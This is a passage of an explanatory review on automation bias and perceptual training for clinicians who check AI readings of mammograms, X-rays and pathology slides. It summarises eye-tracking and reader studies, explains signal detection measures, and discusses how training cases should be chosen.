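# Perceptual training and automation bias in clinicians who review AI diagnostic readings

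## Reviewing an AI reading, and the ways it goes wrong

Perceptual training is practice in classifying or locating findings on many images, with feedback after each one. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary evidence, including what one sees for oneself. Clinicians increasingly view X-rays, scans and tissue slides alongside an AI reading, which is the finding, mark, score or diagnosis that an AI system gives for the case. The clinician who sees that reading and makes the final decision (the reviewer) may accept it when it is wrong. It is hard to say from existing research whether perceptual training helps reviewers catch these errors, because studies of perceptual training have mostly measured how well people read images unaided, while studies of automation bias have mostly tested reviewers who had no special training for the task.

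Most reviewing of AI readings happens in radiology. Knowable Magazine reported that by early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices, roughly three-quarters of them for radiology. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told the magazine that the resulting job is to evaluate AI decisions, the vast majority of which are correct, and pick out the rare errors.

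### A screening mammogram with AI marks

In an invented but ordinary case, a 56-year-old woman with no symptoms attends routine breast screening. A radiographer takes four X-ray images, two of each breast from different angles, and software analyses them before a radiologist opens the file. The radiologist then sees an outline around a small patch in the upper outer part of the left breast, and a suspicion score of 78 out of 100 for the whole examination. The radiologist has to know how the vendor defines this scale, because a score of 78 does not necessarily mean a 78% chance of cancer.

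Expert radiologists can pick out subtle abnormalities on mammograms and chest X-rays after seeing the image for only 250 milliseconds, according to *A Review of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* (Waite, Farooq and colleagues, 2020). A popular explanation is that experts take in the whole image before they inspect any part of it. If the AI's outline is already on the screen, it is presumably part of that first impression.

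Slower work follows. The reviewer compares the left breast with the right, and both with earlier mammograms if there are any, then enlarges the outlined patch and asks whether it is a mass or just normal tissue that overlaps in the projection. The outline does not settle that. The reviewer also has to search everything outside it, since the software may have missed a second lesion, or marked something harmless and missed the only lesion there is. Among the known causes of missed diagnoses, Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, list "satisfaction of search", where a reader who has found one lesion leaves others undetected. An AI mark could plausibly have the same effect. At the end the reviewer either calls the woman back for more imaging or returns her to routine screening. (In many European programmes a second radiologist reads the same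 images.)

Here the reviewer could see the AI reading from the start. This is convenient, but it leaves no record of what the reviewer would have concluded alone. A department could instead ask for an unaided reading first, and only then reveal the AI's outline and score. The reviewer could then change the answer, and both answers would be kept. The department could count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI reading, and how often they corrected a wrong one.

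Some systems also draft the report, which the reviewer checks against the images, edits and signs. A careful reviewer can question a false statement in the draft, but nothing in the draft points to a finding it leaves out. The reviewer will catch that omission only by reading the images more or less from scratch.

### Who makes the final decision

In all of these arrangements a clinician has the last word. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) cites the World Health Organization's principle that the final decision should remain with humans. There is also a practical argument for this. Langlotz imagines an AI tool that detects 95% of the lung nodules on chest scans, compared with 90% for radiologists, and points out that the radiologist will still find some of the 5% that the tool missed. If the reviewer found 90% of those missed nodules, the pair would detect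 99.5%. This is a generous upper limit, because nodules that are hard for software to detect are often hard for people too, and the calculation assumes that the reviewer searches as well with the AI reading on the screen as without it.

Gitau, who works on AI for bone marrow slides, worries that the assumption will become less sound over time, because pathologists who leave routine analysis to the software may lose the "perceptual fluency" they need to notice when it is wrong. He gives no measurements to support this, but it is one reason to consider training experienced staff as well as students.

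European law will also require human oversight of AI in medical imaging, but the requirement does not apply yet. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 obliges providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and says those people should be aware of automation bias. The high-risk rules were due to apply to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the same date, and FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices among the products concerned. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply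 by 2 August 2030.

Even the 2028 date may not hold for diagnostic software. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the rules on medical devices and amend the annex through which the AI Act applies to them. TÜV-Verband, the German association of technical inspection bodies, warned in a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), that the reform could take medical devices out of the Act. Its members are paid to test products, so it is not neutral. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026, and TÜV-Verband repeated its objection to exemptions the same day.

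Providers and deployers of AI systems already have a weaker duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. Before the 2026 amendment, they had to ensure it. This duty gives hospitals a legal reason to train their reviewers, but it does not set a level of skill that reviewers must reach.

### Names for the errors

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission error | Missing a problem because the AI system did not flag it | The software puts no mark on a mammogram with a faint distortion of the tissue, and the reviewer reports it as normal |
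| Commission error | Acting on something the AI system wrongly asserted | The software outlines a blood vessel on a chest scan as a nodule, and the reviewer orders a follow-up scan |
| Automation bias | Favouring the system's output over contrary evidence, including one's own perception | A dermatologist sees a harmless mole, then sees "melanoma, 92%" on the screen and sets her own impression aside |
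| Complacency | Checking less closely because the system has been reliable | After months of correct results from a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, a radiologist scrolls quickly through a "negative" scan and passes over a thin bleed |
| Over-reliance | Accepting an AI reading that is wrong | A pathologist agrees with the software that a biopsy is benign, and the slide contains cancer |
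| Under-reliance | Rejecting an AI reading that is right | An emergency doctor dismisses a correctly marked wrist fracture because the same software marked a fold in a bandage the day before |

Writers use terms such as "complacency" in different ways. Knowable Magazine, for example, applies it both to declining vigilance and to any case in which a clinician trusts an AI system that has missed something. It is more useful to separate behaviour from its explanation. Over-reliance and under-reliance can be counted, but a count alone can't establish that automation bias or complacency caused them. A reviewer who accepts a false "normal" might well have missed the cancer unaided, in which case the AI reading did no additional harm. To show that it did, an experimenter needs unaided readings of the same or comparable images. The difference can be large. In one study the magazine mentions, incorrect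 AI predictions made even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately.

Hospitals rarely have that comparison, and rates of agreement are a tempting but imperfect substitute. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, suggests talking to any radiologist who accepts 99 of 100 results from a tool that is only 95% accurate. If five of the 100 results were wrong, that radiologist accepted at least four of them. But a radiologist who accepts exactly 95 may have rejected five correct results and accepted all five wrong ones.

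### Three ways to miss a finding

Suppose the mammogram also contains a small cluster of calcifications low in the right breast, and the software has not marked it. The reviewer can miss it in three ways, which researchers distinguish by tracking the reviewer's eyes. In a search error, the reviewer never looks at the cluster. In a recognition error, the reviewer looks at it, but for less than the 500 to 1,000 milliseconds (depending on the type of imaging) that researchers consider necessary to take in a lesion's features. In a decision error, the reviewer looks at it for long enough but dismisses it as unimportant.

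An AI mark in the right place can prevent a search error almost by itself, because it draws the reviewer's eye, but it helps less if the reviewer looks at the spot and judges it harmless. If the software misses the lesion, the reviewer must find it, recognise it and take it seriously without help.

However, gaze is an imperfect guide to what a reader saw. A reader can look at a spot for a long time without taking in the relevant features, or see something without fixating on it, particularly in a scan with hundreds of slices. According to the 2020 review by Waite and colleagues, radiologists searching chest CT for nodules look directly at only about 27% to 69% of the lung tissue and have to rely on peripheral vision for the rest.

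The same review puts perceptual errors at 42% to 80% of all interpretive errors in radiology. That range is less reliable than it appears. Only search and recognition errors are strictly perceptual, but nobody tracks radiologists' eyes in routine practice, so the usual convention is to count every missed finding as perceptual, including decision errors. The underlying samples are also unusual. One consisted of 182 cases presented at a problem case conference, of which 43% involved false negative or false positive readings, so that figure includes more than missed findings. In another, Kim and Mansfield reviewed 656 examinations in which a radiologist's error had delayed the diagnosis. They classed 42% as missed findings with no identifiable cause and another 42% as missed findings with a likely cause, such as satisfaction of search or a misleading clinical history. Together, these make up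 84%, which is above the top of the quoted range.

Cases like these come to attention because something went wrong, and other experts judge what counts as an error. Missed findings seem to be the largest class of radiological error, but it is much less certain how many of them better perception would have prevented.

Radiologists were deferring to other people's readings before AI readings existed. Kim and Mansfield include "alliterative error" among their causes of mistakes, meaning that a radiologist repeats a mistake from an earlier report because they trust that report too much.

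### Training the eye

A lecture on breast imaging might teach that a mass with spiky edges is more suspicious than one with smooth edges. Students can learn this rule in a minute and still be unable to apply it to a faint, half-hidden mass in dense tissue. In perceptual training, they would see a few hundred masses, commit to an answer on each and learn immediately whether they were right. The training aims to improve what they can see, whether or not they can put it into words.

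Lectures and rules may not be enough to teach expert perception. Waite and colleagues note in their 2019 review that knowing what to look for does not ensure expert perception or stop people from mistaking overlapping shadows for nodules. Rules about where to look have had mixed results. Teachers of chest radiography often recommend "systematic viewing", a fixed order for inspecting the anatomy. Van Geel and colleagues found that students who had learned it covered more of the image but diagnosed no better, and Kok and colleagues found similar results. However, physician assistants who learned specific eye movements for chest X-rays got better at identifying nodules.

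Experts reading plain X-rays decide where to look next based on what they find, rather than following a fixed order. They are also poor at describing how they view images, so their advice is a doubtful basis for rules.

This kind of expertise seems to be narrow. Nodine and colleagues found that radiologists searched the crowded scenes of the *Where's Waldo* children's books about as well as laypeople did. Designers of perceptual training therefore have to ask whether it transfers, meaning whether improvement also appears on images, tasks or people other than those in the training.

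Perceptual training also differs from instruction about the AI system. Kottler wants radiologists to know, for instance, that a certain tool will be wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. A reviewer can use that fact without getting any better at reading scans. Many physicians do not get such instruction. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, more than a quarter of the physicians who answered said they had received no training about AI, and only 11% said they had received a lot. Error-exposure training goes further than instruction by showing people actual mistakes made by the system they will use. A programme could combine it with perceptual training, but then no one could tell from a good result which of the two had worked.

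### Measuring a reader

In 1949 the radiologist Leo Henry Garland found that his colleagues erred on 33% of films that contained an abnormality. In ordinary practice, where many studies are normal, the error rate is about 4%. The same reader could have both error rates, so researchers report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that a reader calls diseased, separately from specificity, the share of healthy cases that the reader calls healthy.

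Sensitivity and specificity also apply to an AI system. Suppose 2,000 women attend screening, ten of them have cancer, and the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. It will flag nine of the cancers and also 199 healthy women, so about 22 of every 23 flags are false alarms. The tenth cancer will be among the 1,792 examinations without a flag. A reviewer therefore gets plenty of practice dismissing false flags but almost none finding cancers the software missed, and may not learn of a missed cancer until much later, if at all.

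Neither measure is enough to show that somebody sees better. A reader can raise sensitivity simply by calling more images abnormal, at the price of specificity. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates the two things with a simple model. Each image gives the reader some amount of evidence for disease. Diseased images give more of it on average, but the amounts vary, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves, and the reader calls abnormal whatever exceeds a certain threshold. From the hit rate (the same as sensitivity) and the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) one can calculate:

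d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve below which that proportion of the area lies, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1, so a reader with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

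Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A d′ of zero means the reader is guessing. The decision threshold, c, measures how much evidence the reader needs before calling a case abnormal. It is positive for readers who need a lot and negative for those who need little. The formulas assume that both curves are equally wide, which may not be true of real data. They also break down when a reader scores exactly 0% or 100%, which happens easily in small tests, and researchers then have to apply a correction.

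Kottler describes automation bias and complacency as "letting the AI change the radiologist's level of suspicion without realizing it". In signal detection terms, this is a shift in c. A mark lowers the threshold for the spot it surrounds, and the absence of a mark raises it elsewhere. Perceptual training is supposed to raise d′. A warning not to trust the software might only push c back the other way, so that reviewers accept fewer wrong AI readings but reject more right ones, without seeing any better.

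## What a wrong AI reading does to a reviewer's search and decision

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement of what happens when software leaves a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, they tracked the eyes of ten NHS Breast Screening Programme readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, who each read the same 60 mammograms twice. The readers first worked unaided. Six weeks later they read the cases again with Lunit, a commercial AI system that outlines suspicious regions and scores each one out of 100. They could see every outline that scored 10 or more.

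The researchers chose the cases so that the software would often be wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and wrongly flagged 14 healthy women. It was right about the remaining 32, of which 26 were cancers.

When the software had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI reading on the screen. There were only 14 such cancers, so a typical reader found ten without the AI reading and five or six with it.

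The readers recalled fewer of those 14 healthy women when the screen showed false flags, and specificity rose from 21% without the flags to 39% with them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something for recall when unaided. Only two did so when the screen showed three outlines, scored 35, 35 and 10.

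The readers' eye movements changed much less than their answers. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with the AI reading and 0.47 without it. On the false flags, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with the AI reading and 0.56 without it. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract reports them for the false flags. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the researchers saw no change in gaze where the AI was right.

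### Search or decision

Taib and colleagues take the lower fixation rate as a sign of reduced search effort. In an opinion piece for AuntMinnieEurope, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Filippo Pesapane goes further and treats the eye-tracking data as the explanation for the fall in sensitivity.

Lost search is unlikely to explain the 32-point fall. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case without any outlines, and over that time a difference of 0.03 fixations per second comes to less than one fixation. For lost search to explain the fall, that one missing fixation would repeatedly have to be the one that would have landed on the cancer.

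Still, a fixation rate is an average over the whole examination, so it doesn't show where readers looked. A reader who studies an outlined patch in the left breast and never looks at an unmarked cancer in the right may make as many fixations per second as before. To settle the matter, researchers would have to sort the missed cancers into search, recognition and decision errors.

The false flags give some evidence that the readers changed how they decided. In those cases the software had already outlined something suspicious, so the readers hardly had to search for it. They seem to have looked at it slightly more briefly than before and judged it harmless more often.

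Signal detection theory allows a rough estimate if one treats the 14 missed cancers and the 14 false flags as a single test. Unaided, the readers had a hit rate of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 79%, which gives a d′ of about −0.25 and a c of −0.68. With the AI reading, the rates were 39% and 61%, so d′ was −0.56 and c was 0. The negative d′ means that readers called a larger share of the healthy women abnormal than of the women with cancer. The researchers had picked these cases because the software misread them, and people evidently tended to misread them too. Most of the change is in c, which means the readers required much more evidence before they recalled anyone. The drop in d′ could easily be noise, since the calculation uses medians from ten people and two small groups of cases.

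It is less clear what moved the threshold. The AI reading is the most obvious explanation, since even an outline may reassure a reader if the score beside it is only 35 out of 100. However, the aided round always came second, and readers who know they are in an experiment with many cancers may recall more cases at first and fewer later. The study had no group that read the cases twice without AI, so it can't separate this drift from the effect of the software. The 26 cancers that the software marked correctly provide a partial check, because a general drift towards "normal" should make readers miss some of those too, unless the marks counteract it.

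Training reviewers to search unmarked tissue makes sense if they miss cancers because they never look at them. It will do little for a reviewer who looks directly at a cancer but dismisses it because the AI did not outline it.

### A narrower search with better results

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) found a larger change in gaze than the British study by Taib and colleagues, along with better performance, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*. Twelve radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without an AI system that scored suspicious regions. With AI, their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, a reduction of about a seventh, whereas the fixation rate in the British study fell by about a sixteenth.

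Yet the radiologists became more accurate. Their area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither increase was statistically significant. Reading time hardly changed.

Looking at less of the breast therefore saves effort when the software's marks are in the right places but is dangerous when they are not. The two studies probably disagree mainly because Taib and colleagues filled nearly half of their test set with software errors, whereas Gommers and colleagues balanced theirs between women with and without cancer.

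The radiologists' gaze times support the idea that much of an AI reading's influence comes after the search. They took about as long to first look at the lesion with AI as without it (3.8 and 3.4 seconds, a difference that chance could explain), but then looked at it for 5.4 seconds with AI and 4.4 without. In the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, Jessie Gommers suggested that high AI scores made readers take a second look and low scores reassured them. She also warned that over-reliance on AI could lead to missed cancers, but considered the risk relatively low because the software performs about as well as radiologists.

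This may not hold for other images or displays. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* was a pilot study of chest X-rays with software marks visible from the start. Its readers spent longer on each image but found the lesions sooner.

### False suggestions and experience

The usual benchmark for automation bias in mammography is *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023). The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, using suggestions from a simulated system presented as AI. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

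Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?* that inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Thomas Dratsch said in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* that he had not expected such an effect on highly experienced readers.

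These percentages are for two different sets of mammograms, one with right suggestions and one with wrong ones, not for aided and unaided readings of the same set. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, which could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain 60 points of it.

Experience made the biggest difference when the false suggestion was too alarming. When the supposed AI put a mammogram in too high a category, inexperienced readers scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. A small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern. Its nine readers reviewed scans in which the AI had marked harmless variations in the blood vessels as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers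 rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without the marks, but only seven with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times either way.

Experienced readers may thus be better protected against commission errors than against omission errors. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, notes a similar contrast within the British study, where readers handled false marks well but succumbed to automation bias when the software missed a cancer. One plausible reason is that experts can inspect and reject a false mark, but nothing prompts them to check a spot the software left unmarked. But this comparison mostly draws on different studies and tasks, and even the very experienced readers in the study by Dratsch and colleagues chose the wrong category more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

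A much larger experiment makes the role of experience look different again. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students. The participants had to choose between a normal ear, an acute infection and fluid behind the eardrum without acute infection. Immediately afterwards they saw the same photographs in a new order, together with probability scores that one of the researchers had invented. For three photographs, the highest score went to a wrong diagnosis. On those three, accuracy changed as follows:

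| Clinical experience | Unaided | With the wrong AI reading | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | 18 |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| 6 to 10 years | 42% | 27% | 15 |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | 20 |

Wrong AI readings lowered the most experienced doctors' accuracy by at least as many points as any other group's. Hedman and colleagues conclude that incorrect suggestions did not mislead these doctors, who did have the best score on the study's index of automation bias. But they were more accurate with a wrong AI reading because they had been more accurate without one. Students lost about half of their correct answers and the most experienced doctors a little over a third, so experience may also have given some protection, though three photographs are too few to be sure.

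### Correct judgements overturned

Hedman and colleagues recorded participants' answers before and after they saw the AI reading. On the three photographs with misleading AI readings, participants first gave 322 correct answers, then changed 174 of them (54%) to wrong ones.

Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since people who answer a hard question twice don't always give the same answer. The other 18 photographs, where the AI reading was right, provide a rough estimate of how often this happens: participants abandoned a correct answer in 284 of 3,132 cases, or 9%. The background rate was probably higher for the three misleading photographs because they were harder. Unaided, participants were right 41% of the time on those three, compared with 67% on the rest. Even so, inconsistency alone seems unlikely to explain the 54%.

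*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate from pathology that seems low by comparison. In the study, 28 pathology experts, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with the output of a real AI system. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a certain kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements (7%), an expert who had been right the first time followed the AI to the wrong side.

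However, the 560 include every image that the AI read correctly or that the expert had already got wrong. On those images, a wrong AI reading could not have overturned a correct judgement. Anyone comparing automation bias figures needs to check the denominators first, because dividing the 174 overturned answers in the eardrum study by all 5,439 aided answers would lower its rate from 54% to about 3%.

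The pathologists also switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but only 29 times. Overall, following the AI made their decisions around the 25% cutoff slightly worse. Their estimates were still closer to the truth on average with the AI than without it, so better average accuracy can hide worse decisions near a cutoff.

The pathologists judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. They made 19 such harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. But the average error in those judgements was larger with the countdown, at about 28 percentage points compared with 19, and the pathologists gave more weight to the AI's number. These are too few cases to say much about time pressure in a busy laboratory, where it comes from the number of specimens.

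In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of a fixed order by randomly assigning eight pathologists to start with or without AI and having them switch after at least two weeks. The pathologists ranged from newly qualified to specialists in head and neck disease, and each graded 115 biopsies, most from the larynx. The AI readings helped overall, and sensitivity for invasive cancer rose from 83% to 89%.

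The pathologists still missed a cancer in 35 of 312 aided readings. The AI had also missed it in 19 of these, all from six slides that had technical flaws or an unusual appearance. The pathologist had recognised the cancer unaided in only five of the 19, and those five readings are the study's best evidence that the AI did harm. In most of the other 16 misses, the AI had correctly identified a cancer and the pathologist downgraded it to a precancerous change, which is under-reliance on the AI.

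The software showed a low confidence score for all six slides it got wrong. A newly qualified pathologist and a non-specialist still followed it and gave diagnoses as mild as normal tissue, while two specialists settled on a severe precancerous change that would at least have prompted treatment. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues draw lessons from this for young pathologists, but a few readings by four people are weak evidence about age or training.

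### Reviewers who overrule the AI

Reviewers also reject wrong AI readings in large numbers. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested a commercial tool on X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disease that makes bones fragile and often unusually shaped. The tool's developers had not trained it specifically on such patients, and it missed 80 of 206 fractures. Seven radiologists with a special interest in children's imaging missed 41 on average when working alone.

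If the radiologists had simply deferred to the tool in the second round, they would have missed about 80 fractures, as the tool did. Their average number of misses rose only to 47, so the average radiologist still reported at least 33 fractures that the tool had left unmarked. Their false alarms fell from 59 to 36, and the share of examinations they classified correctly rose from 83% to 91%. The tool improved their performance even though it was worse than they were, mainly by making them less prone to report fractures that weren't there.

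But each radiologist also withdrew, on average, about 16 real fractures that they had found the first time and the tool had not marked. They had found at least 38 such fractures, so they kept more than half. The overall result resembles the one from British breast screening, with fewer false alarms and fewer real findings in the aided round.

Here too the aided round always came second, at least eight weeks after the first. The radiologists also withdrew their marks on nearly nine real fractures each that the tool had marked, which deference to the tool can't explain. This suggests that people are inconsistent from one round to the next, and perhaps more cautious the second time. Pauling and colleagues recommend that future studies include radiologists who read twice without AI.

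Other experts partly discounted bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.74 in their final answer when it was closer to the truth than their own estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. In the biopsy study, the AI misclassified three severe precancerous changes as cancer. The pathologists corrected all three, although the AI had displayed high confidence in two of them.

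### Why the rates differ

These results depend heavily on how many errors the researchers planted. The AI reading was wrong for 28 of the 60 mammograms in the British study, 12 of the last 40 in the simulated study and three of the 21 eardrums. Screening software in routine use errs far less often, and it is hard to predict how that changes reviewers' behaviour. Readers who notice frequent errors may become suspicious. If so, the experiments understate over-reliance in practice. Clauser similarly warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to software performing well may overlook a deterioration after an update.

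How common cancer is in a test set also matters. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, points out that people miss more targets when targets are rare. He estimates that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have cancer, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). In the study by Gommers and colleagues, half of the women had cancer.

On the other hand, a high rate of over-reliance causes little total harm if the software seldom errs. In the earlier example, ten of 2,000 women have cancer and the software marks nine of the ten. If reviewers found the unmarked cancer 39% of the time instead of 71%, they would miss about one more cancer per 6,000 women. A gain of four percentage points in sensitivity on the marked cancers would make up for that. This may be why reviewers over-rely on AI in experiments, yet AI-supported screening does well in practice.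 In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women that Sánchez summarises, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and no more cancers than with standard reading came to light between screening rounds.

Prior trust also differs between studies. Dratsch and colleagues built trust with ten correct suggestions, and Sánchez warns against taking their figures as estimates for routine screening. But reviewers seem to need little reason to trust an AI system. The Swedish doctors knew nothing about the system that misled them, and the British readers had little experience with AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

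The difficulty of the cases may matter most. The misleading eardrum cases were hard to diagnose even without the AI, and the cancers that both pathologists and the software missed came from six difficult slides. Signal detection theory explains why difficulty should matter. In the British study, the fall in sensitivity from 71% to 39% corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.8 standard deviations. That shift changed about a third of the answers because the evidence for these cancers was already close to the threshold. If the cancers had been obvious enough for readers to find 98% of them unaided, the same shift would have left sensitivity at about 89%.

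If this model is right, perceptual training could protect reviewers even if the AI reading still biased them as much as before. A cancer that stands out more clearly to a trained reviewer lies further from the threshold, so a wrong AI reading would have to bias the reviewer more strongly to cause a miss.

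## Building perceptual training: cases, feedback, order and amount

Perceptual training can protect a reviewer only if it changes what that person sees, which depends on the images, the feedback and the amount of practice. Experiments have compared some of these options, mostly with students or members of the public, who saw no AI readings. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about catching an AI system's errors.

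### Choosing the finding

Training has to start with fairly specific material, because general search practice doesn't seem to be enough. In *Improving Radiology Trainees' Perception Using Where's Waldo* (2022), trainees who practised on the picture books searched radiology images more efficiently afterwards, but they became little better at detecting abnormalities.

Some findings suit this kind of training better than others. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, taught novices to recognise hip fractures, and the best of them matched board-certified radiologists after less than an hour of training. The top of the thigh bone is easy to find on an X-ray, so a trainee can compare it with a mental picture of a normal one.

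In *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) used a harder task, grading the amount of fat in a liver on ultrasound from 1 (normal) to 7 (severe). Their trainees improved but stayed well short of the experts. When asked how they graded the images, the radiologists said they relied partly on reasoning. For example, a radiologist might notice from the blood vessels that the operator had set the machine's gain too high, and then look for different cues. Trainees are unlikely to learn this kind of reasoning from a few hundred images with feedback.

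Cancers that the local software tends to miss probably belong in the training set for people who review AI readings, but among plenty of easier ones. A hospital could collect cancers that the software left unmarked and that a human reader or a later examination found. These cancers are often hard for people too, and novices seem to learn least about the hardest images. In *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020), trainees who had practised on chest X-rays for four days detected 66% of the most obvious tumours on new images, but only 41% of the most subtle ones. The latter was no better than guessing, since they also called 41% of healthy images cancerous. Chen and colleagues found that people learned less when the training set contained extra images of the kinds that novices find difficult.

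### Cases with a reliable answer

If the recorded diagnosis is wrong, trainees learn the mistake from the feedback. Biopsy is the usual safeguard for cancers. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, Jacoby and Kellman (2026) used biopsy where appropriate to verify the images for a training experiment on ten kinds of skin lesion. For healthy cases, the safeguard can be a clear examination a year or two later.

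No objective test was available for the liver images, so Marris and colleagues asked five experts to grade 505 livers. They dropped every liver that any expert rated more than one grade from the group's average, which left 386. *Blending electronic techniques with traditional teaching methods to enhance chest X-ray interpretation* (2025) describes a similar rule, which accepted an X-ray only if three specialists agreed. Such rules make the answers more reliable, but they also remove the ambiguous cases that reviewers may most need to practice on.

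Software can avoid the problem by adding the signs of disease itself. Borgbjerg, Thompson and colleagues built Perception Trainer, a free web application that adds artificial nodules to real chest X-rays, and described it in *Towards AI-augmented radiology education* (2023). An AI model first outlines the lungs. The program then generates a slightly irregular blob, matches its noise and brightness to the lung behind it, blurs it and blends it in at a random spot. Trainees choose the number, size, opacity and sharpness of the nodules. They mark the nodules they find, and the program shows correct marks in green and incorrect ones in red, along with a list of every nodule it inserted.

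This gives trainees an almost unlimited supply of cases, but they might learn to recognise an artificial cue, such as a trace of the blending, instead of the disease. Three radiologists who rated real and simulated nodules could not reliably tell them apart, but a trainee who sees hundreds of them with feedback may notice something the radiologists did not. Random placement is also unrealistic. When Sha and colleagues mapped the tumours in their real X-rays, there appeared to be more in the outer parts of the lungs.

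Borgbjerg and colleagues did not test whether anyone learned from their application, though they cite earlier work in which trainees improved with manually inserted nodules. Testing people on real nodules can expose an artificial cue, because someone who has learned only the cue will improve only on simulated ones. Real images can contain such cues too, for example if all the cancers come from one hospital and all the normal cases from another.

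### How many cases should show disease

A set of 400 mammograms would contain one or two cancers at the 0.4% cancer rate of a screening population. Training designers therefore include far more disease than trainees will see in practice, often in half of the cases. This higher rate affects how trainees make decisions as well as how much they learn.

In *Chest X-ray evaluation training* (Van Geel, Kok and colleagues, 2019), 103 medical students practised on 20 chest X-rays. Twelve were the same for everyone. The other eight were all abnormal for some students and all normal for the rest, so normal images made up either 30% or 70% of the practice set. All students then took the same test of 20 X-rays, 60% of them normal. Some students watched a video lecture before practising and others afterwards. The table averages over both orders, and its d′ and c values are rough estimates from those averages.

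| Normal images in practice | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 56% | 2.0 | −0.87 |
| 70% | 89% | 70% | 1.8 | −0.37 |

Just eight images moved the students' threshold by half a standard deviation. The difference in d′ is too small to mean much, especially with sensitivity so close to 100%. Both groups named the correct disease about equally often. Van Geel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Pusic and colleagues found the same trade-off among emergency residents, so having some clinical experience evidently does not prevent it.

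Signal detection theory also predicts how far a threshold should move. If the costs of a miss and a false alarm stay the same, the best threshold rises as disease becomes rarer:

change in c = ln(old odds of disease ÷ new odds of disease) ÷ d′

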